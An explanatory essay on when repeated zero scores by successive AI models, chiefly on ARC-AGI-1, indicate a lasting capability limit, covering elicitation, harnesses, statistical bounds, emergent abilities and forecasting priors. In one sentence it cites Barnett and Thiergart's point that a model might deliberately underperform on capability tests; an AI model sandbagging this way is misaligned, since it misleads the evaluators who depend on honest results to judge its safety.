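# Repeated zero scores by successive AI models as evidence of a lasting capability limit

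## What a run of zeros can mean

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of 1,000 visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out a rule it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver must find the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. People do this well. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on one of the harder subsets. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its successor GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an announcement by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

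In the middle of 2024 that record could be read in two ways. Either the models lacked something that more of the same would never supply, or they were getting closer and their progress had barely begun to show in the scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had reached 90.5% on the benchmark by December 2025. The outcome does not settle which reading the evidence favoured beforehand, because a run of zeros looks the same whether it is about to end or will last for decades. When do repeated failures by successive models show a real limit, and when are they just what one would see shortly before the first success?

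The answer matters to developers and governments because both rely on tests for dangerous capabilities. The developers' safety plans that Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examined in *Declare and Justify* assume that a model is probably safe to release if it fails stand-in tasks for hacking or weapons design. Britain's AI Security Institute is more cautious. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it considers the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

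### How a score comes about

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and an *attempt* is one run of a model on one task. A language model's output varies between runs, so testers often make several attempts at each task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this to make its results more stable. Testers can then report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in k attempts. The choice of k matters a lot when scores are near zero. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving a task on a single attempt has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts.

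A model always attempts a task through a *harness*, the software that gives it the task, sets which tools it can use and what it keeps in memory, and fixes the form its answer must take. Testers can put more or less work into the harness and the prompt. This work is called *elicitation*, and it aims to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the purpose of elicitation as finding the upper end of what a model can do, to avoid underestimating it.

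A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A *reasoning model* is one trained, mainly by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning), to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes running both in the same harness as GPT-4o, so the harness can't explain any difference in score.

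A *generation* is a new round of leading models, whether or not developers have changed how they train or run them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that between 2020 and early 2024 developers scaled language models up more than 10,000-fold while progress on ARC-AGI-1 stayed slow. The generations of those years differed mostly in size, so their failures were stronger evidence about what scaling can achieve than about what changes in training or running the models can achieve.

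Every test has a *floor*, the lowest score it can record, and it can't detect improvement too small to raise a model's score above that floor. A *flat record* is a run of zero or near-zero scores on the same test by several successive generations of models.

### Three claims that rest on the same zero

People use a score of zero to support three claims: that the model failed this test, that it cannot do the task, and that future models will not do it either.

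The claim "this model failed this test" is close to plain observation, but it still depends on how the test was run. GPT-3 scored 0% on the 400 puzzles of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set when prompted directly, with no search or retraining around the model. GPT-4o's 5% came from a different set of 100 "semi-private" puzzles; Chollet and colleagues give it 9% on the public set. That score is still poor, but the rise from 0% to 9% on the same set is nearly twice what the usual summary suggests. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the performance is only a claim about a test configuration. Its audit of published evaluations found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on.

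A score of zero shows that a model failed under the conditions tested, while saying that it cannot do the task also makes a claim about conditions nobody has tested. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the step from failure to inability as an inference to the best explanation, which holds only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the ability. Often such an explanation exists. Cognitive scientists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Most interesting tasks also require several abilities at once, as *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) points out, so a failure alone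 does not show which ability was missing.

Repetition across similar tasks helps rule out accidental failures. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item an observation rather than a diagnosis, and requires consistent failure over structurally similar items before calling it a weakness. But consistent failure can still come from a cause that all the items share, such as the harness.

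The harness can hide much of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let data spill past the memory reserved for it). Project Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o alone scored 5%. The programmer Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write thousands of small programs per puzzle, ran them, and selected among them by how well they reproduced the worked examples. His system scored 43% on the same puzzles.

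It is unclear how much of that 43% is due to GPT-4o. Brute-force program search with no language model had already solved 20% of a comparable private set in 2020, so the search must account for some of the score. The distinction matters less to a user or an attacker, who gets the whole system. Still, the example shows that "can" and "cannot" mean little until someone specifies how much help is allowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of researchers, includes this condition in its definition of capabilities, which covers what a system can do "in specific conditions".

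Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to know that they have elicited everything. They add that a model might deliberately underperform. They seem right that a failed test can't prove a model lacks an ability, but their claim is probably too strong if it is about evidence, since a failure after months of serious elicitation ought to count for more than a failure after one plain prompt. They themselves relax the standard for misuse by people, where testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities.

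Predicting that future models will also fail a task is different from evaluating an existing model. Testers who doubt a result on an existing model can test it again with better tools, but they can only make inferences about a model that does not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart therefore list the assumptions for each activity separately. To judge an existing model safe, testers must have thought of all the relevant threats, chosen stand-in tasks that a dangerous model could not fail, and elicited the model's abilities adequately. The list for forecasts has seven assumptions, including that testers are tracking everything that will change between this model and the next, such as architecture, data quality and training set-up as well as computing power. Forecasters could earn trust with a record of correct predictions, but none exists yet, and there may not be many generations of models in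 which to build one.

"GPT-4o cannot do this" could therefore be true whether or not its successor can do it. Yet writers move from claims about one model to claims about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited frame their conclusions in terms of "AI" as a category. The median paper, however, tested models that trailed the best available at the time by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a common capability index. They did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, so the audit doesn't show how many of those conclusions were wrong.

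### Three kinds of limit

A forecast that models will keep failing needs a reason to think the failure will outlast developers' future changes. Some possible reasons hold for much longer than others.

A *limit in principle* is a barrier that no system of the stated kind can pass, whatever its size or training. A kitchen scale that displays whole grams cannot sort letters that differ by a tenth of a gram, and neither can a bigger scale with the same display. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves more generally that an AI system must get at least one of two inputs wrong if it cannot tell them apart and no single response is right for both. The proof is secure, but it covers only systems that really cannot tell the two inputs apart. Even on a test made entirely of such pairs, a system could still earn up to half the marks. A score of zero would need another cause, such as a scoring rule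 that gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right.

A *limit of the method* is a barrier that stops one way of building or running models but may not stop another. Most people, for example, cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads but can do it easily on paper. Counting the letters in "strawberry" has been a stock example of failure in language models, which *Deflating Deflationism* attributes to the form in which they receive text. The word may reach the model as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters inside them, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Chollet and colleagues also diagnosed a limit of the method in ARC-AGI-1. They argued that models that stay frozen after training cannot adapt to a new kind of puzzle. The brute-force result of 2020 fits that diagnosis, since it showed that a computer could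 solve at least some of the puzzles. A limit of this kind is a good reason to expect more zeros while the method stays the same, but no reason to expect them once it changes.

A *limit of the test* is a zero caused by the items, the scoring or the test conditions. A pupil who writes "½" gets no marks if the answer key accepts only "0.5". Models can also score zero because a question is ambiguous or their answer is extracted incorrectly. Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written after finding a better solution for the user than the one its testers had in mind. Such zeros can last the longest because greater ability doesn't remove them, and for the same reason they provide no information about the models.

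### Improvement below the floor

Successive models may also score zero when there is no lasting limit. Suppose a task takes ten steps, any error ruins the answer, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time will complete the task about once in 10,000 attempts. At 50% per step it will succeed about once in 1,000, and at 80% about once in nine. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the first two models would almost always score zero or close to it, and the third would be expected to solve about eleven. Someone who saw only the scores would report two generations without progress and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy per step had risen with each model.

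This explanation is weak because it fits any series of unchanged scores, so it needs support from a measurement finer than the score. One option is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to different answers. A model that cannot produce the format a test requires may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes for false-belief tests.

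*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on programming problems in deliberately strange languages such as Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Most results above the easiest of its four tiers are 0%, across all five models and all five strategies tested. The paper predicts that these scores will rise as models improve, but the zeros are not evidence for or against that prediction. The benchmark also records whether each failed program would not compile, crashed while running, or ran and gave the wrong result. If the next generation of models still scored zero, but fewer of their programs failed to compile and more ran and gave the wrong result, that would be progress the score had missed.

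## How strongly repeated failure counts, in numbers

A model that fails a task ten times out of ten may still have a true success rate, the share of attempts it would get right in the long run, well above zero. If the attempts are independent, a model with success rate p fails n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would therefore fail all ten attempts in about 60% of such tests, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would do so in about 11%. Statisticians usually reject only those success rates that would produce the observed failures less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate compatible with n straight failures at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 26% for ten attempts.

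For larger numbers of attempts, this bound is approximately 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which medical researchers use when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. After a hundred failures, the success rate could still be as high as 3%, and after a thousand, 0.3%. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain from questions they cannot answer reliably, treats a question as beyond the model when every sampled answer is wrong. That label is loose, since by the paper's own calculation the success rate could still be as high as 13.4% after 16 wrong answers out of 16, and that bound has only 90% confidence.

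Ruling out very small rates takes a lot of testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to harmful outputs. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts without a harmful output to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, but the largest test suite the paper reviewed had 2,100.

How testers spread the attempts also matters. Ten failed attempts at one puzzle limit the plausible success rate for that puzzle only. One failed attempt at each of 100 puzzles gives an upper bound of 3% on the average success rate across similar puzzles, and a model could have that average by reliably solving three puzzles in every hundred and never solving the rest.

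### Five hundred zeros from five models

If five successive models each fail all 100 tasks on a benchmark, there are 500 zeros. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.6% if the attempts were independent, but they are far from independent. The models face the same tasks, have probably learned from much of the same text, and may run in the same harness, so whatever made the first model fail a given task is likely to make the second fail it too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the scores in a group always agree and the whole group counts as one observation.

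For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If each model's 100 results are a group and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 500 zeros count as about ten independent attempts and the bound is back at 26%. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about 46 attempts, and the bound is about 6%.

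Testers cannot estimate the correlation from the zeros, because doing so requires scores that vary. The usual formulas for error bars, including the one that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* adjusts for groups, give an error of exactly zero when every score is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for small tests in general. In its simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should across different sample sizes. When all the scores are the same, even that method needs an assumption about the correlation. Testers could get a rough value from an easier benchmark on which the same models sometimes succeed.

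Even a correct bound for the five models would not apply to the sixth, which has its own success rate. Similarly, testing 500 bolts from five factories does not bound the defect rate of bolts from a sixth factory that uses different steel.

Counting each generation as a single trial is one way to get a bound that does apply to the next model. Five failures out of five then leave a chance of up to 45% that the sixth succeeds. That bound is very loose, and it still assumes that all six generations are like draws from the same pool, although developers deliberately change models to improve them.

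When a model acquires a capability also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. The same capability appeared at different points in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. If large models behave the same way, one generation may fail a task where another training run of the same size would have succeeded.

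### A worked example with a possible limit

None of these bounds gives the probability that there is a limit. To estimate that, a forecaster has to start with a probability assigned before seeing the evidence (a *prior*) and update it with Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true.

Suppose that either a limit of the current method guarantees a zero on a benchmark for as long as developers keep that method, or there is no limit and each new generation has a 30% chance of the first success. A forecaster considers the two equally likely, and then five generations using the same method all score zero. That result was certain if there is a limit, and had a probability of 0.7^5, or about 0.168, if there isn't. The zeros were therefore about six times as probable with a limit as without one, which raises the forecaster's probability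 of a limit from 50% to 86%.

If the method stays the same, the next generation has about a 4% chance of success, which is the 14% chance that there is no limit times the 30% chance of success without one. But developers may change the method. Suppose each generation has a 20% chance of bringing a new method, and a new method gets past the limit half the time. Each generation then has a 10% chance of success even if there is a limit. If there is no limit, the chance stays at 30%. Before any of the zeros, the overall chance for a given generation was 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. After five zeros, it is 0.86 × 10% + 0.14 × 30%, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success in the next three generations is about one in three.

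The 30% was an arbitrary choice. The table shows what happens with other values, keeping everything else the same.

| Chance of first success per generation, if there is no limit | Probability of a limit after five zeros | Chance for the next generation, before any zeros | Chance for the next generation, after five zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 86% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 97% | 30% | 11% |

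The probability of a limit depends heavily on the assumed chance of success. Five failures are strong evidence of a limit to someone who expected quick success, but much weaker evidence to someone who expected slow progress. But the forecasts for the next generation all fall between 10% and 13%, and a forecaster who is 97% sure of a limit can give almost the same forecast as one who is 63% sure.

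By this stage, the forecast depends mainly on the chance of a new method. With the original 30%, the chance of success in the next generation is 4% if no new method can arrive and 26% if there is a 50% chance that one does. The five zeros can't be used to estimate the chance of a new method, because all five came from the old one. That estimate has to use other evidence, such as what developers are trying and how often such attempts have worked on other tasks.

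The example also leaves out the possibility that the test is broken. Suppose the forecaster had started with 50% on no limit, 40% on a limit of the method and 10% on a broken test. Either a limit of the method or a broken test would make five zeros certain, so the zeros raise both probabilities by the same factor, to about 68% and 17%. A limit of the method will remain four times as probable as a broken test however many more zeros follow. Only examining the test's items and scoring can change that ratio.

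### Steady progress under an all-or-nothing score

The constant 30% is the least realistic part of the example. If models are improving, the chance of a first success should rise with each generation, and on long tasks it can rise suddenly. Under the assumptions of the earlier ten-step example, but with 30 steps, a model that gets 80% of steps right completes the task about 0.1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 21% of the time, and at 98%, 55% of the time.

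A run of zeros can be very weak evidence of a limit when a task requires many steps to all be correct. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks of 30 independent steps each, and five successive models might get 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of steps right. Even though these models face no limit, the chance that all five score zero is about 87%. If a forecaster starts at 50/50 and knows that progress without a limit would look like this, the five zeros raise the probability of a limit only to 54%. A sixth model with 85% accuracy per step would have a better than even chance of solving at least one task.

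The same five zeros can justify 86% or 54% confidence in a limit, depending on how the forecaster thinks success comes about. Real errors are not independent, and models sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so these percentages are only rough, but the general effect does not depend on their exact values.

A well-known dispute about language models depends on this arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases of *emergent abilities*, which smaller models lack and larger models have. For example, GPT-3's score on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), then jumped. According to the paper, nobody could have predicted the jump by extrapolating from the near-zero scores.

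Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring might be causing the jumps. A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As with steps, the probabilities multiply, so a model that gets each token right with probability p gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of roughly p^L. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

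They also tested the explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. In a test more relevant to repeated zeros, they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated extra questions, and every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. The apparent zeros had come from using too few questions to detect a low success rate, as one would suspect from the rule of three.

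Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the exact answer is often what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for a close answer like 37. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't help determine whether a zero reflects a limit. More relevantly, he also replied that he and his colleagues had found six BIG-Bench tasks on which models assigned steadily more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. This showed that the models were improving, but it hadn't enabled the researchers to predict when the scores would rise.

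Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains why it can be so hard to judge how far a model is from succeeding. An athlete's jump gets higher gradually, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once the jump is near a metre. Anyone can measure the jump and compare it with the hurdle, but for many reasoning tasks nobody knows in advance which simpler skills are needed, so there is nothing comparable to measure.

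Partial scores can also mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that counting wrong tokens treats an answer with one wrong digit as nearly right, even if that digit puts it off by thousands. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds a different fault in the Brier score, which measures the gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the right answer, with lower scores being better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, which is twice as good even though neither model's answer depends on the question.

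Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models were trained on addition from different random starting points, and their results still fell into two separate groups under a continuous measure of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. When successive models all score zero, a finer score is therefore well worth having, but a sudden success remains possible even if the finer score is also flat.

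A rising score on a finer measure doesn't guarantee that a capability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used early signs inside small models to predict when a capability would appear. As a check, it included training runs in which the model could not acquire the capability, because the researchers had removed the necessary data or changed the architecture. In one artificial language, the simplest early sign gave a false alarm in all ten of these blocked runs, because it was useful to the model for another reason. A stricter rule based on the known mechanism gave no false alarms. However, the mechanism is known for few benchmarks on which successive models have scored zero, and the results cover only small models.

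### What counts as a trial

So far each generation has counted as one trial, but some generations change much more than others. The problem is clearest in a framework that Tom Davidson developed in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human.

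Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures in a row, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, so five failures would leave 1/7. But it also gives the first trial a chance of 1/2, which is absurdly high for an ambitious project. Applied in 1956, when AI research began, with each year as one trial, the rule would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

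He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + n/v), where v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. With v = 1, as in Laplace's rule, this is 1/(N + n). Lower starting estimates fall more slowly, because someone who expected a long wait finds early failures unsurprising. It takes ten failures to halve a starting chance of 1/10 and a hundred to halve 1/100.

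Suppose five successive models fail while training compute rises tenfold in total, and the next model will use ten times as much compute again. Two forecasters both start with a 1/10 chance of success. One counts each generation as a trial, so she has seen five failures and gives the next model a 1/15 chance. The other counts each tenfold increase in compute as a trial, so he has seen one failure and gives the same model a 1/11 chance. Compute is usually the better unit when the models differ mainly in size, because the number of releases depends more on a company's schedule than on how much it has tried.

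The Word in Context benchmark shows that a capability limit can be diagnosed from very few real trials. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. A later model, Chinchilla, also failed. But Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a larger Google model, then scored above chance without the major architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. PaLM had used only about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so two models had failed before a tenfold increase in compute had been tested even once.

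Davidson's forecasts vary nearly fourfold depending on what he counts as a trial. With his central starting chance of 1/300 per year, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year is a trial. It is 8% when he counts researchers' working years and 15% when he counts increases in compute, because he expected both to grow quickly. He adjusts the starting chance to suit each unit, which is essential because a chance of 1/10 per generation is a different belief from a chance of 1/10 per tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster needs a reason for whichever one they choose.

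The framework also requires a start date for the count, chosen so that failures before it are little evidence about the chance of success after it. If a new way of training models makes the old failures largely irrelevant, the count returns to zero and the chance returns to whatever the forecaster would give a first attempt. Restarting the count for every new product name would be a mistake, as would continuing it unchanged after a real change in how models work.

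Davidson acknowledges that the framework assumes a constant underlying chance and ignores evidence about how close the goal is. It therefore tends to be too optimistic about the near future when systems are still far off. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework on the forum LessWrong, objects that a "first trial" is too vague to have a sensible probability. That objection has some force for AGI, but less for a benchmark, where the first model to take the test is easy to identify. Even for a benchmark, the choice of 1/10 still needs to be justified.

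### Where the starting odds come from

Davidson recommends weighing several *reference classes*, or groups of similar past cases, by their relevance. For a benchmark that models keep failing, the obvious reference class is other tasks that models once failed. BIG-Bench is one of the few sources that list many such tasks at a fixed time.

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of them by how scores changed with model size. They classed 45 as flat, meaning that no model did better than guessing. Guessing on a multiple-choice task earns some points, so scores on a flat task need not be zero. Another 42 tasks had stayed at chance level for every earlier model, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, until one of the PaLM models did better. So just before PaLM, 87 tasks looked flat, and PaLM beat chance on 42 of them, or 48%.

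That is a high success rate for one new family of models. If a limit had kept PaLM from succeeding on half of the 87 tasks, PaLM would have had to succeed on nearly all the others to reach that rate. A forecaster who used the worked example's assumptions, an even chance of a limit and a 30% chance of success if there is none, would have been much too pessimistic about these tasks.

The 48% figure needs adjustment before it is applied to other benchmarks. A model can rise above chance by gaining a few points and still be far from solving the task. The comparison also covers only one step between model families, and the models differed in more than size. On 14 tasks, the middle-sized PaLM did better than chance where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, although it had fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest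 that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. Some of the 42 successes may therefore be due to changes in method rather than size.

The 45 tasks that stayed flat are also not independent of one another. They include eight of the 13 tasks labelled as visual reasoning, which Wei and colleagues attribute to language models not being designed for visual reasoning. Some of the flat tasks require a model to recognise pictures made of typed characters. A model that could take in images directly might score better on several of these at once, and the lack of that ability might explain why a model fails them all. A high proportion of the tasks that involve several steps, long texts or computer code were also flat.

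Suzgun and colleagues (2022) found that existing models improved on several tasks where scores had stayed flat as models grew, once they were asked to write out a chain of thought. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 on which the best models had scored far below people. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had already suggested that written reasoning helps most when a task takes several steps, the model is large and scores on the task have barely risen with model size. A flat curve on a multi-step task was therefore, if anything, a reason to try prompting the model differently, since the zeros were evidence about models that had to answer at once.

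Models have since improved much more dramatically on at least one of the 45 tasks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1). But famous successes are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens. People remember and write about the benchmarks that models suddenly passed, while models could still be scoring at chance on a task that nobody has run since 2022 without anyone noticing.

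A fair base rate would need a list of tasks fixed before anyone knew the outcome, such as the 45, and results on every task from each later generation of models. Whoever compiled it would have to set a single standard of success in advance, remove tasks with faulty answers, group tasks that fail for the same reason, and record whether the model's size, its training or the way it was run had changed when each task was first solved. BIG-Bench has been public for years, so some later models may have seen the answers in training, and a fair count would need fresh questions of the same kind. Because a benchmark built from known failures starts at zero by design, the count should also include tasks chosen for other reasons.

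Such a count would give separate rates for larger models and for new methods, whereas PaLM's 48% combines them. The worked example needs the first rate for its 30% and the second for its 10%.

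## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: near zero until reasoning models

ARC-AGI-1 was one of the 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no model had beaten chance by 2022. It is a useful case because François Chollet gave a specific reason for the failures while they were still happening, and that reason can be checked against later scores.

### What the puzzles test

A puzzle usually comes with two to five worked examples. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Language models normally receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. Here is a small invented puzzle in that form, with 0 for an empty cell:

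```
           Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input      0 3 0         5 0 0         0 8 4
           0 0 0         0 0 2         0 0 0
           0 0 0         6 0 0         0 1 0

Output     0 0 0         0 0 0           ?
           0 0 0         5 0 0
           0 3 0         6 0 2
```

The first example suggests that coloured cells move to the bottom row. In the second, the 5 comes to rest on top of the 6, so a cell stops when it lands on another one. So the rule is that coloured cells fall, and the answer is an empty top row, then 0 8 0, then 0 1 4. The solver gets two tries at each test grid and earns credit only if every cell is right.

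Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one helps little with the next. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, because a system can become very good at a single task through practice alone. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the puzzles were built to resist the memorising that had produced superhuman results in games such as Go. They require only ideas that children have by about age four, such as counting and the persistence of objects, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain a failure.

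### The scores from GPT-3 to o3

Scores on ARC Prize's semi-private set are more reliable than scores on the public evaluation set, because developers may have trained on the public puzzles. The table combines results from Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2* and two ARC Prize announcements.

| Model | Date | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | not given | 0% |
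| GPT-4 | 2023 | near 0% (set not specified) | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 14% | 21% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | 21.2% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| o3 as released, medium setting | spring 2025 | 53.0% | not given |

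Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, matched o1-preview on the public set while taking about 0.3 minutes per puzzle, against 4.2 for o1-preview. The common description of this record as near zero until reasoning models arrived leaves out that result. Because the two models matched, the first reasoning models looked like a small step. The large jump came three months later with o3-preview, an unreleased version of OpenAI's next model.

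ARC Prize tested o3-preview with 6 and with 1,024 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle. The token counts work out at roughly 56,000 per attempt in both settings, about the length of a short book. Six of these long attempts produced most of the improvement over GPT-4o, and using about 170 times as many added only 12 points to the score.

ARC Prize estimates that those attempts cost $26 per puzzle at the smaller setting and $4,560 at the larger, based on the prices OpenAI later charged for a related model. *ARC-AGI-2* estimates $200 and $20,000. A person would do the same work for about $5.

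The comparison with earlier models is also imperfect, because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, a separate collection of 400 easier puzzles that Chollet published to show solvers the format. ARC Prize had no version without that training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. Its score of 53% was lower, which could reflect less computing power per puzzle, different training or both, but it was still more than ten times GPT-4o's score.

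### Why Chollet expected larger models to keep failing

In ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 result, Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from text. The model retrieves the program that fits a prompt and runs it. With enough training data, this can produce any level of skill at a familiar task. But an ARC puzzle needs a program that isn't in the store, so the solver has to build one from parts. In the falling-cells puzzle, the parts might be "move down" and "stop at an obstacle". Chollet thought language models had plenty of parts but no way to put them together while answering. In his view, a larger model trained on more text would have more parts but still couldn't combine them.

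This is a claim about a limit of the method, and it had better support than the zero scores alone. The strongest evidence came from *test-time training*, in which a system briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's worked examples before using it to produce an answer. Chollet and colleagues report that a team using this technique scored 53.5% on the private set in the 2024 contest, whereas no system that predicted the answer directly with an unchanging model had scored above 11%. The score rose when contestants changed what Chollet had blamed for the failures, which is better evidence about the cause than zero scores from another generation of models would have been.

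The 11% figure seems to conflict with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14% in the same report. It may apply only to the private puzzles, which are never given to commercial models. Either way, the gap between 14% and 53.5% is large.

Later work also suggests that the earlier models did not fail because they were too small. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles in about 20 minutes each on a single graphics card. Its designers built it for these grids, so it lacks GPT-4o's general abilities, but it shows that adapting to each puzzle can achieve more than a vast amount of stored knowledge.

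Chollet's claim was also testable. If he was right, models that don't adapt while answering should keep doing badly however large they become. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models, which don't adapt this way, still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

He overstated the case when he wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". He acknowledged that he could only speculate about how o3 worked, and guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought while a second model judged which were promising. Outsiders could see that o3 wrote very long chains of thought, but not whether OpenAI had changed the design of the underlying network. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that developers had to change how they trained and ran their models.

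### What search could already do

Well before o3, programs without a language model were solving many of the puzzles by brute-force search. They tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one turned every example input into its output. Chollet said this technique could score up to 50% and pointed out that GPT-4o scored far lower, at 5%.

The 50% figure counts every private puzzle that at least one of the 913 teams in the 2020 contest solved, which was 49% of them. The best single entry scored 20%. The combined figure is like pass@k with a very large k, and no single system had to choose the right answer from all those entries. A fairer figure is the 40% that the best single brute-force entry had reached by 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues. That is still eight times GPT-4o's score, though the two were measured on different hidden sets.

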